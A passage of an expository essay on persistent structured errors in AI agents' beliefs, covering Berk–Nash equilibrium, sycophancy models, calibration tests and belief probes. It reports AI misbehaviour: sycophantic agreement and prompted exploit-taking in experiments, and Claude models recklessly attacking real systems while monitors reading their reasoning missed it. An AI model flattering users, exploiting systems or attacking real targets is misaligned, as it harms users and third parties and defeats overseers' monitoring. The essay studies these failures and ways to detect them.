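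The misfit K(σ, θ) of a model θ is forward KL, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. Bayes' rule gradually eliminates every model except those with the smallest misfit. After t rounds, the odds of model θ₁ against model θ₂ have changed by a factor of roughly exp(−t[K(σ, θ₁) − K(σ, θ₂)]).

A strategy σ is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if some belief gives probability only to the models with the smallest misfit under σ and makes every action in σ look optimal. The agent's actions then produce data for which its wrong model is the best fit among those it considers, and the same actions look optimal under that model.

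One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is an instructor who ignores regression to the mean. A student performs twice, with scores s and s′ drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. After the first performance, the instructor praises or criticises the student. She wants s′ to be high, and she loses κ|s| in reputation if she criticises an above-average performance or praises a below-average one. Her feedback has no effect on s′, so she should always be honest, but she believes that s′ equals s plus an effect of her feedback plus noise.

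Suppose she criticises everyone who scores below some cutoff c. These students average less than zero the first time and zero the second time, so they seem to improve. The effects that best fit her data are

θ_C = −E[s | s < c] for criticism and θ_P = −E[s | s > c] for praise.

The teacher's estimate of the effect of criticism, θ_C, is positive, and her estimate of the effect of praise, θ_P, is negative. She therefore prefers to criticise an above-average student whenever the student's score s is below (θ_C − θ_P)/κ, which in equilibrium equals her cutoff c. If κ is 1.81, the cutoff is about 1, and she believes that criticism raises the next score by 0.29 and that praise lowers it by 1.53. She then criticises 84% of her students, including the 34% who scored between 0 and 1 and deserved praise.

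Teaching more students would not change her mind, because those she criticises do gain 0.29 on average and those she praises do lose 1.53. If she chose her feedback by tossing a coin, both fitted effects would be zero, but she has seen nothing that would lead her to try this. She would also correct her belief if her model allowed for regression to the mean.

The instructor has a good aim, but anyone who knew her mistake could predict that she would be too critical. Some other wrong models do no harm. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker faces a progressive tax. If he thinks the tax takes a constant share of his income, he underestimates the tax on his next pound and works too much. If he instead thinks the tax is a fixed amount plus a constant rate on each pound, he is still wrong, but under the example's assumptions he learns the right rate on his next pound and works the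 right amount.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a learner's behaviour settles, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. They do not prove that behaviour always settles, or that a learner who optimises exactly can reach every such equilibrium.

### How far the theory applies to approximation

The instructor does exact inference with a wrong model, whereas a bounded agent may do approximate inference with a correct one. The flood agent's model of the rivers is correct, so Berk–Nash theory gives no reason for it to go wrong. Its error would persist only if it repeated the same approximation every day and never used past floods to correct its forecasts.

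The analogy is closest when an agent learns its world model through an approximation. In Turner and Sahani's example, variational learning settled on the wrong value for the persistence of a hidden quantity, however much data it received. An agent that acted on such a model would keep a false model of the world, and its actions would affect which data it saw next, as the instructor's do. Both the instructor and the variational learner end up with the best option in a restricted set, where "best" depends on a KL divergence.

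Bayes' rule picks the model closest to the world in forward KL, but a variational fit usually picks the distribution closest to the posterior in reverse KL. Esponda and Pouzo's convergence theorem assumes exact updating, so it does not cover an agent that updates approximately. Sampling errors fit the theory even less well, because they can change from run to run and need not correspond to any single wrong model. Berk–Nash equilibrium therefore shows one way errors can persist despite experience, but it does not show that approximation errors do.

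### Sycophancy as an equilibrium

*Sycophancy* in language models means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that it results from learning with a wrong model of what earns approval. In their theory, an agent either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects them. Agreeing earns a reward with probability p_S and correcting with probability p_H. The agent wrongly assumes that these probabilities add up to one, so if agreeing earns a reward with probability θ, it thinks correcting does so with probability 1 − θ.

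If the agent agrees in a share π of its answers, the value of θ that best fits its data is

θ* = π p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H).

The agent prefers to agree when θ* is above 0.5. Suppose that p_S is 0.6 and p_H is 0.8, so honesty yields more. An agent that always agrees finds θ* = 0.6, concludes that correcting would yield only 0.4, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects finds θ* = 0.2 and keeps correcting. The agent's preference switches at π = 0.75.

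| p_S (agreeing) | p_H (correcting) | Agent with the wrong model | Agent with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Corrects | Corrects |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Agrees | Agrees |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Can settle on either | Corrects |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Switches back and forth | Corrects |

In the last row, each action earns so little reward that the other seems better to the agent. Honesty is the only behaviour that can persist if and only if p_H > 0.5 > p_S, whereas for an agent with a correct model, p_H > p_S is enough. On this account, developers who reward honesty more than flattery may still get flattery. Xu and colleagues apply the same equations to hallucination, replacing agreement with a fluent falsehood and correction with a less polished truth.

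The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the agent does not keep separate tallies for agreeing and correcting. An agent that did, and tried both often enough, would learn which worked better. Xu and colleagues chose their model as a simple representative of many possible ones, and they give no direct evidence that a language model represents approval this way.

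### What the experiments on six models measured

Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In each round, a user stated a falsehood, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose to agree or correct the user. A program then gave a score of 1 with probability p_S if the model agreed or p_H if it corrected the user, and 0 otherwise. The researchers prompted the model to maximise "user satisfaction" and to check its history, which contained only the previous ten rounds, for what had earned rewards. They ran 50 rounds ten times for each pair of probabilities in a 10 × 10 grid, and measured behaviour in the last ten rounds of each run.

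The results broadly matched the theory. The models almost always corrected the user when only correcting earned a high reward, and mostly agreed when only agreeing did. When both earned a high reward, runs differed widely, and in some the models kept agreeing. The models switched most often when neither earned a high reward.

The first two results don't distinguish the theory from its rivals, since any competent learner would choose the action with the higher reward. The other two are more informative, but they could occur without a false belief. For example, an agent could repeat an action after a reward and switch after a failure, without forming any belief about probabilities. If both actions are rewarded 90% of the time, it stays with each for ten rounds on average, so different runs end with different behaviour. If both are rewarded 10% of the time, it switches in nine rounds out of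 ten. If correcting the user is rewarded 90% of the time and agreeing 10%, it corrects the user 90% of the time.

The short history is another possible cause. After ten rounds of agreement, it contains no evidence about whether correcting earns a reward, so even a learner with a correct model might stay with an action that seemed good enough. The experiment recorded only what the models did. Asking them how likely each action was to earn a reward would have tested the theory more directly, because the supposed error is assuming that the two probabilities must add up to one. Agreement also doesn't show that a model believed the earth was flat, since its instructions were to win points.

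A second experiment concerned deception. An honest report earned 10 points. An exploit earned 100 if it succeeded and lost 100 if the security system caught it, so exploiting had the higher expected score only if the chance of being caught was below 45%. In the theory, an agent that cannot believe the chance is 45% or higher will keep exploiting however often it is caught, while an agent that cannot believe it is below 45% will always report honestly.

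Here the researchers wrote the beliefs into the prompts. They told the "overconfident" agent that the risk was below 10% and that it rarely changed this estimate, even after failures. It exploited nearly every time, even when the system always caught it. They told the "pessimistic" agent that the risk was above 90% and that safety was its highest priority, and it almost never exploited, even when there was no risk. They told a third agent to use the observed frequency but keep its estimate between 10% and 60%. It exploited less as the real risk rose, but often did not stop completely above the 45% threshold.

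These results show that a belief stated in a prompt can control a model's choices despite contrary evidence. That supports the claim that agents plan with their beliefs, although the models may have been playing the roles they were given. The results are not evidence that models form such beliefs by themselves, or that their own false beliefs would persist despite the same feedback.

Xu and colleagues recommend designing agents that cannot hold the optimistic beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. This could work for one known decision, but a belief that prevents an unsafe action there can be dangerous in another decision. An agent certain that security systems catch over 90% of intruders might not attack a system, but it would also spend too little on defending one.

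*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a less specific form of caution. Its agent Ingrid holds a set of probability distributions and judges each action by the distribution under which it does worst. She refuses the bets on which Bob lost an average of 0.475 a round, so she loses nothing. She doesn't need to know which false belief would be safe, but if her set is too broad, she will also refuse bets she should take.

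### Would a good learner correct the pattern?

Anyone who notices a regular error can take advantage of it, so a good learner might be expected to remove it. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues made this idea precise in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices for tickets, each of which pays 1 if a particular statement turns out to be true. A trader is any betting strategy that a computer can run in polynomial time. It exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no such trader can exploit it, and they constructed an algorithm that meets this criterion.

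Suppose a reasoner assigns 80% probability to each claim in an endless series, but only 60% of the claims are true. A trader who sells a ticket on each claim for 0.80 gains 0.20 per ticket on average, so its profits have no limit. A reasoner that satisfies the criterion must therefore eventually stop making this error. A simple trader could find structured errors. The criterion applies to reasoners that cannot compute everything their evidence implies, so being bounded does not by itself make an agent repeat the same mistake forever.

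But the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite time. A reasoner could set its prices arbitrarily for the first million days and still satisfy the criterion. For rare disasters, the correction may come too late. If an agent puts the probability of a disaster at one in 100,000 when it is actually one in 1,000, it takes 693 trials to have an even chance of seeing one. A trader who bet against the agent would profit only when disasters happened, so the agent's estimate would be corrected only after the harm had occurred.

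Some bets are never settled because the agent never tries the option they concern. A commuter who always takes the main road gets no evidence about the detour, and the theorems on under-exploration show that this can keep an agent's choices wrong permanently. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and no one has shown that today's AI systems satisfy the logical induction criterion.

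Ordinary training offers similar but weaker protection. It tends to remove errors that often lower the reward, but it has less effect on errors in rare problems and may reinforce errors that raters like. Structured errors are therefore most likely to persist where feedback is rare, misleading or dependent on actions that the agent avoids. There is much less reason to expect them to persist in frequent tasks with prompt, accurate feedback.

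### Mistaken or misaligned?

If an agent with acceptable goals does harm because of a false belief, one could call it incompetent rather than misaligned, just as a doctor who misreads a test is different from one who wants to hurt patients. On this view, the agent would do what its developers want if it had better information, so the remedy is better inference, and the problem should shrink as agents become more capable.

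The opposing view is that alignment concerns what a system reliably does. An agent with one persistent false belief may be competent at everything else, including carrying out the harmful plan that the belief leads to. Xu and colleagues take this view when they call sycophancy and deception "rational misalignment". Hägele and colleagues use a measure with a similar implication, since it counts any consistent deviation from the intended result as bias, whatever its cause.

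A simple identity shows why behaviour alone may not settle the matter. If q is the agent's belief, p the correct one and u its utility, then

Σ q(h) u(a, h) = Σ p(h) [q(h) / p(h)] u(a, h),

provided that p gives some probability to everything that q does. An agent with a false belief therefore makes the same choices as one with a correct belief and distorted values. Recall the agent that refused to pay 100 to prevent a disaster costing a million, because it put the probability at one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000. It acted almost exactly like an agent that knew the true odds but valued the loss at 10,000.

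The two agents may act differently once someone shows them convincing evidence of the true odds. The mistaken agent should buy the precaution, while the one with distorted values should still refuse. This difference matters more for repairing a system than what we call the problem.

Anthropic's researchers used a test of this kind after Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July 2026 the company said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September after a fuller investigation, concluding that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated and that they had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

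The investigators restarted the models from points in the original records and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Stronger signs that the targets were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the investigators added clues that the attack was not allowed, the model went ahead much less often. A mistaken belief explains its behaviour better than it explains that of Mythos 5, although Anthropic also considers it reckless to have attacked a real company without checking.

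When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence on its own, they were much more likely to read it as a sign of a real system. This resembles the confirmation bias in Lange's experiments, where an early belief affected how later images were interpreted. But the instructions were evidence too, and an exact reasoner who had read them would also need stronger signs before concluding that the system was real. So the comparison is evidence of a bias but doesn't show which process produced it, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

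Mythos 5's actions may have led to its false beliefs, whereas in the argument from structured errors a false belief leads to a harmful plan. Anthropic's interpretation is that the model selectively read the evidence in ways that justified what it was already doing. If so, more accurate inference would not be enough, because the pressure to finish the task would remain. The evidence comes from a few incidents, and tests of the model's internal activity only weakly suggested that its statements differed from its internal state.

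Anthropic ran new monitors on the records and found that those reading the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they came to share the model's false belief that the environment was simulated.

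## How structured errors can be detected

Anthropic's monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they judged the model's beliefs by its own reasoning. To find a structured error, a tester needs to compare the agent's belief with something other than the reasoning behind it, such as simulated problems with known answers, the agent's other statements, later events, its actions or its internal activity. Few testers have all of these, so they choose a test mostly by what they have access to.

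### Simulated problems with known answers

An engineer who knows the agent's prior and likelihood can test the agent's method on problems simulated from them, but a single problem is weak evidence of how well the method works. Suppose the prior for a quantity is N(0, 1) and a measurement adds noise with variance 1. If the true value is 0 but an unlucky measurement reads 3, the exact posterior has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the truth is more than two standard deviations from the mean. A faulty program that makes every standard deviation ten times too large would report a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 7.1, and would seem to do better because the truth is well within one standard deviation.

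*Simulation-based calibration* (SBC) uses many problems instead. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, set out the procedure:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate data from the likelihood, given that value.
3. Run the method on the data and draw L values from the posterior it returns.
4. Count how many of the L values are below the true one. This count, from 0 to L, is the rank.
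5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If inference is exact, the true value and the L draws all come from the same posterior given the data, so the true value is equally likely to take any of the L + 1 ranks. The histogram of ranks is then flat, apart from noise.

The shape of an uneven histogram indicates the kind of error. If the method's posteriors are too narrow, the true value is too often below or above most of the draws, and the histogram is U-shaped. If the posteriors are too wide, the histogram has a hump in the middle. If the draws are too low on average, the true value is too often above most of them, so high ranks are too common.

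The example of the two boats with correlated positions would produce both symmetrical shapes. The mean-field fit gives each position a variance of 0.19 instead of 1, so the lowest and highest tenths of the ranks would each contain about 29% of the runs. The fit overstates the variance of the distance between the boats, so for the distance each of these tenths would contain only 4%. An engineer who plotted only the positions would conclude that the method was overconfident and miss its underconfidence about the distance.

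Talts and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of a simple linear regression and found that a widely used variational program gave badly biased estimates of the slope. On the same model, a good MCMC program gave a flat histogram. Successive MCMC samples resemble one another, which causes spikes at both ends of the histogram even when the method is sound. Keeping only widely spaced samples fixes this. The test also takes a lot of computation for methods that start again with each dataset, but much less for a trained network that produces its estimate in a single pass.

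A *coverage test* is a simpler version of simulation-based calibration (SBC). It counts how often an agent's 95% intervals contain the true value. For the mean-field boats, they do so about 61% of the time. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) explains that SBC in effect checks the coverage of intervals of many widths at once.

### What simulated tests miss

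An agent that ignores its evidence and always reports the prior passes ordinary simulation-based calibration (SBC). The true values and the agent's draws both come from the prior, so the ranks of the true values among those draws are uniform. Modrák and colleagues show that errors of this kind cancel across datasets. In their example, the agent's draws are too low when the data are high and too high when the data are low, and the two lopsided rank histograms add up to a flat one.

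Ranking a quantity that depends on both the data and the unknowns can detect errors that ranking the unknowns alone misses. A good general choice is the likelihood, the probability of the data given each draw. If an agent ignores its data and samples from the prior, its draws fit the data worse than the true value does, so the true value's likelihood ranks too high. In simulations, ranking the likelihood revealed such an agent after only a handful of runs, while ranking the unknowns never did.

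Ranking the likelihood also detected a fit that had the right variance for each of two unknowns but left out their correlation, an error that ranking the unknowns themselves again missed. It was weak at detecting small omissions, and when the agent ignored one data point out of twenty, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations. Modrák and colleagues prove that for any error, some data-dependent quantity will reveal it. But the quantity they construct requires the exact posterior, so in practice testers have to guess where the errors are likely to be.

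A method can also be well calibrated on average but fail on the data the agent has observed. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts simulation-based calibration to check inference conditional on those data, and applies it to cases that include a neuroscience model with amortised inference.

None of these tests can detect misspecification, because they simulate the world using the agent's own model. For example, the driver who has never heard of the petrol thieves would pass all of them.

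### Checking the weights

Another diagnostic works on a single real dataset. It uses the product of prior and likelihood, which a program can compute at any point even when it cannot compute the normalising sum. The tester draws values from the approximation q and divides this product by q at each one. The resulting ratios are the importance sampling weights, up to a constant. If q is too narrow, a few draws in its tails have very large ratios.

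Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, measure how heavy this tail is by fitting a generalised Pareto, a standard distribution for extreme values, to the largest ratios (the top 190 of 4,000 draws, for example). The fit gives an estimate, *k-hat*, of the distribution's shape parameter, k. When k is above 0.5, the ratios have infinite variance. In practice, reweighting works well when k-hat is below 0.5 and acceptably up to 0.7, but is unreliable above that.

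For a mean-field fit to two unknowns with equal variances and a positive correlation ρ, k is exactly equal to ρ. In the boat example ρ is 0.9, so k is also 0.9, and the test correctly flags the fit.

*Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) proposed k-hat as a general check on variational inference. On a leukaemia dataset with 7,129 features and 72 observations, variational inference took minutes where MCMC took hours, but k-hat was 9.8, indicating a poor fit, and the approximation had missed a peak in the posterior. They also showed that predictive accuracy is a poor substitute for k-hat. When they made the inputs to a regression more correlated, the mean-field fit got worse, but its predictions improved because the prediction problem became easier.

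A low k-hat is much weaker evidence that an approximation is good than a high one is that it is bad. For the rescuer who samples only the eastern path, the weights are nearly equal, so k-hat is close to zero even though the other path is ignored. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend starting the search from several scattered points. SBC would usually detect the missing path, because in half of the simulations the hiker would be on it, and her true position would rank first or last among the rescuer's samples.

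A fit that is too wide can also pass the k-hat check. The independent fit that minimises forward KL has k = 0.47 for a correlation of 0.9, although it put the mill's chance of flooding at 24% instead of 1.3%. Reweighting its samples would correct this error, which is all that a low k-hat indicates. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) gives an example in which an approximation with a k-hat of 0.40 was less accurate than one with 0.55, and it uses k-hat only to decide whether reweighting is safe.

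### Questions whose answers must agree

Nobody can write down the prior and likelihood of a large language model, but a tester can still ask it for probabilities. Filbry and colleagues found Dutch books, which show that such answers often conflict. To tell a structured conflict from a random one, the tester has to know how much the model's answers to the same question vary.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, measured structured errors in Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. For 160 items, each with three possible labels, only one of which applied, they asked Jev for the probability that each label applied and the probability that it did not. These two probabilities should add up to one, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times what chance variation between repeated answers to the same question would produce. Jev also overestimated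 the probability of individual labels, so its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 instead of one.

Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, was less coherent and erred in a different direction. When the researchers read its probabilities from its next token, it answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When it stated its probabilities in text, the average error fell from 0.293 to 0.122 and reversed direction. A bias found with one method of asking may therefore come partly from that method.

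### Why a rational change of mind is unpredictable

Coherence also constrains how beliefs change. Suppose an agent has seen some evidence and gives hypothesis h the probability p(h). It is about to see a further result e. The average of its future belief, weighted by how probable it considers each result, is

Σ p(e) p(h | e) = Σ p(e, h) = p(h),

where the sums run over all possible results. The expected future belief equals the present one. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

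In the car example, the probability of a flat battery is 0.1 before the driver turns the key. The car will fail to start with probability 0.135, and failing would raise the probability of a flat battery to 0.667. It will start with probability 0.865, and starting would lower the probability of a flat battery to 0.012. The average is 0.135 × 0.667 + 0.865 × 0.012, or 0.1. The driver expects to learn something, but she cannot expect to become more confident that the battery is flat, because then she should already be more confident.

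A predictable update therefore reveals an error. An observer who counts old evidence again with each new image will tend to move further in the direction he already leans, while an agent whose beliefs are too extreme will tend to become more moderate. We can detect either pattern without knowing the truth about h.

The formula's average weights each result by the agent's own probability for it. If results occur at different rates, even an exact Bayesian's beliefs can drift predictably, so drift on real questions can come from a misspecified model as well as from approximation.

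### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test of language models' reasoning. For each question, they compared the belief at an earlier point in the reasoning, b, with the later belief, and fitted the line

change in belief = β₀ + M × b + error

by least squares across many questions. The slope M is the Martingale Score. It should be zero if changes in belief are unpredictable. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which the study calls *belief entrenchment*. For example, if beliefs of 70% rise to 72% on average and beliefs of 30% fall to 28%, M is 0.1.

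The questions came from three domains. The first was forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket about events after the models' training data ended. The second was debates from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite arguments against their opinions. In the third, the model acted as the chair of a scientific conference and decided whether to accept a paper based on its abstract and reviews. He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. It received either no special instruction, an instruction to question its prior opinion, or an instruction to argue only for that opinion.

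With step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, domain and instruction. M averaged 0.103 on the forum debates, 0.057 on the conference papers and 0.037 on the forecasts. These figures are for a single step of reasoning, so the drift can accumulate. Asking a model to question its opinion made no significant difference overall. DeepSeek R1 was significantly less entrenched than the other models. In debates about forecasts, no score differed significantly from zero.

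All three negative scores came from models that were told to argue only for their existing opinion while judging papers. This casts some doubt on the measure, because that instruction should have produced the most entrenchment, though it did raise the scores on forecasts.

On the forecasting questions, setups with Martingale Scores further from zero, in either direction, also had less accurate final probabilities. The measure of accuracy was the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. With step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one above 0.25. He and colleagues did not establish such a link for the conference papers, possibly because acceptance decisions are noisy. The link could not be tested on the forum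 debates, which have no right answers. The link on the forecasting questions is a correlation across setups, so it does not prove that entrenchment caused the inaccuracy.

A positive score can also occur when a model reasons well from a starting belief that was too cautious. Its beliefs will then become more extreme on average, but the error lies in the starting belief. He et al. found that updates tended slightly towards the truth, so the reasoning did not only reinforce existing beliefs.

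The way beliefs were measured also makes the results harder to interpret. A separate judge model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and estimated a probability after each step. Its estimates correlated well with those of other models and of two people. But the model being tested may have decided on its answer before writing the first sentence and revealed it only gradually, so the judge's estimate would rise although the model's own belief had not changed. Random errors in the judge's early estimates would have the opposite effect, because an estimate that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one.

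### Letting the model generate its own evidence

A tester can avoid the problem of misspecification by having the model generate the evidence itself. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, showed models a series of coin flips and had them continue it. If a model treats the order of the flips as irrelevant, its probability of heads on the next flip should equal its probability of heads on the hundredth, averaged over the ways it might continue the series. This must hold even if the model is wrong about the coin, because the generated flips come from its own beliefs and contain no new information about the coin.

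After 50 real flips, most models passed the test when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100. Falck and colleagues suggest that small lapses accumulate. If each flip had a 1% chance of a lapse, the chance of at least one lapse would be 22% over 25 flips and 63% over 100. On random numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident about the coin's bias when given few flips.

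These are old models doing artificial tasks. In 2026, *From Drift to Coherence* applied the same idea to multiple-choice questions by having small open models answer one question repeatedly with their earlier answers in context. The models' probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing a model a few of its answers from separate conversations reduced the drift, as did training its early probabilities to match its later ones.

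Settled beliefs were not always accurate. On a test of common sense, Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time when asked directly. Its belief after a long run of repeated answers was right only 50% of the time, unless the run began with answers from separate conversations. Training against drift often improved calibration, but not on every measure. The martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but does not guarantee an accurate belief, because an agent that never changes its mind also satisfies it.

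Repeating the same answer is weak evidence of a sound belief. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen3 model on 995 questions it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Its accuracy fell to 33.8% when it was given misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Some of this change might be reasonable, since other agents' answers are evidence. But a model's answers held up better when it also knew related facts. In one test, Qwen2.5 lost 16% of its accuracy on facts whose related facts it knew well, and 26% on the others. Checking related beliefs can therefore help detect fragile answers that repeating the question would miss.

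### Errors that cancel in the average

A tester can check calibration once outcomes are known, but an overall check can miss structured errors. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of flooding to each of 200 towns. The true chance is 50% in the 100 towns where two rivers meet and 10% in the others. About 60 towns flood, which matches the forecast. But if a barrier is worthwhile wherever the risk exceeds 40%, relying on the forecast leaves the 100 towns where the rivers meet without barriers they should have.

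*Multicalibration*, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, including overlapping groups. Their method searches for a group in which forecasts of a given level are wrong on average, shifts those forecasts, and repeats. If the group contains a share μ of all cases and its average error is δ, the shift reduces the mean squared error by μδ². In the example, each half of the towns has μ = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, so correcting both reduces the error by 0.04, from 0.21 to 0.17. The search must end because the mean squared error cannot fall below zero.

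The tester still has to choose the groups, and a theory of structured errors is most useful at this step. A tester who suspects mean-field inference should compare predictions that depend on sums of correlated quantities with predictions that depend on their differences. Inputs that fall between clusters of training data should form a separate group when testing a neural network, as should rare types of problem when testing an amortised method. Without such guidance, a tester who examines hundreds of groups will find some that look bad by chance.

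*Decision calibration*, which Shengjia Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, groups forecasts by the action they lead the agent to take. Within each group, the predicted losses should match the real ones on average. This test would catch the optimiser's curse, because it checks the chosen options separately. The groups depend on the stakes, so an agent that passes for one set of decisions may fail for another.

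Tests based on outcomes are slow to detect errors about rare disasters, because an agent may act many times before a disaster happens. For these errors, simulated problems provide better evidence than experience.

### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

An observer who sees only an agent's actions may be unable to tell whether the agent has a false belief or different goals, as with the agent that refused to pay for protection against a disaster. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result in 2018. They divided any explanation of behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions. A planner that perfectly pursues a reward behaves identically to one that is given the opposite reward and perfectly pursues the reverse of it. The same actions could also come from a planner that ignores rewards altogether.

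Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because these strange explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. Observers therefore have to assume something about how the agent reasons or what it wants. People routinely make such assumptions when they judge one another, usually without noticing.

With a strong enough assumption, an observer can infer a person's limitations from few actions. *More than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) assumes that a person acts optimally on beliefs distorted by limited memory. Its method runs one particle filter inside another to track the person's changing beliefs and estimate how fast their memory fades. In a simulated navigation task, the method recovered the memory limit from fewer than 100 steps. But the simulated people had exactly the kind of limitation the method assumes. An observer who let goals vary as freely as beliefs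 would face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

### Do stated beliefs match actions?

A tester who can ask an agent for its beliefs as well as observe its actions needs weaker assumptions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* derives two conditions that must hold if a stated probability is the belief behind an agent's choices. Neither requires the tester to know the agent's utilities, and both allow for some randomness in its choices.

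One condition is that the stated belief should contain everything the agent knows that bears on the decision. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of having a disease, then treats half of them and sends the rest home. If 40% of the treated patients have the disease but only 20% of the others do, the model's actions contain information that its stated probability omits. Forecasting the disease from both the action and the stated probability, instead of the probability alone, would reduce the squared error by about 5%.

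An agent that reported random numbers and acted at random would also satisfy that condition. The other condition therefore requires actions to follow beliefs. As the stated probability of disease rises, the model should more often choose the actions that are worth more when the disease is present.

The researchers used diagnostic tasks from four medical settings and asked the models for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so that neither could influence the other. The models' actions revealed information that their stated beliefs left out, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. For these models and tasks, asking for a probability is therefore a fairly good way to learn what guides the choice, though it does not show that the probability is correct.

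### Correcting the belief

A more direct test changes the belief and leaves the stakes alone. Recall the disaster that would cost a million and has a true probability of one in 1,000. Before any correction, three agents would each pay at most 10 to prevent it. One puts the probability at one in 100,000. Another knows the true odds but values the loss at only 10,000. The last always offers 10 and pays no attention to odds. A tester can separate them by announcing the odds convincingly and asking for the highest price each would pay:

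| Announced risk | False belief | Undervalued loss | Ignores the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

We learn more by asking an agent for a price than for a yes or no. The agent that undervalues the loss and the one that ignores the odds behave alike at the true odds, so we can tell them apart only by testing them at the larger risk.

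The test works only if the belief changes. An agent that sticks to its first impression may discount the stated odds, so the tester should measure the belief again before interpreting the price. The announcement may also hint at which answer the tester wants. To control for this, the tester can use a second message that emphasises the danger just as strongly but gives no information about its probability. An agent that merely wants to please should respond to both messages.

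In a variation that can show where a false belief comes from, the tester gives the agent more computation (such as extra samples, longer reasoning or the ability to run code) instead of new evidence. If the belief then moves towards the truth, approximation was at least part of the cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro's beliefs about invented proteins, for example, improved once it could run a simulation. If the belief stays wrong however much the agent computes, but changes when someone suggests a hypothesis it had not considered, the more likely cause is misspecification. This is the driver's situation, since the driver would need to hear about the thieves.

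### Reading beliefs from activations

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for its beliefs without relying on its statements. However, the probes that recovered belief-state geometry in small transformers, and hidden opponents' strategies in larger models, learn from examples with known answers, so a probe may work out part of the answer itself. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* points out that the labels bring in outside information, which makes it harder to call the result the model's belief.

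In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a probe that needs no labels. It uses a coherence check to look for beliefs, searching a model's internal activity for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. But other features also reverse when a statement is negated, such as whether a character in the text believes it, so researchers still need to change the activity along that direction and see whether the model's choices change too.

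For a flood forecaster or a medical model, such a reading could show an overconfident belief before it leads to action. This would be especially valuable for rare disasters, where waiting for outcomes is slow and harmful. Reward training can also make a model give the same answer every time while it remains uncertain, and the reading could reveal that uncertainty.

Even a perfect probe would show only what the agent believes, not what its evidence supports. If Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation, an accurate probe would show that belief. To recognise the belief as an error, a monitor would have to weigh the evidence about the target independently, preferably before seeing the model's interpretation of it.
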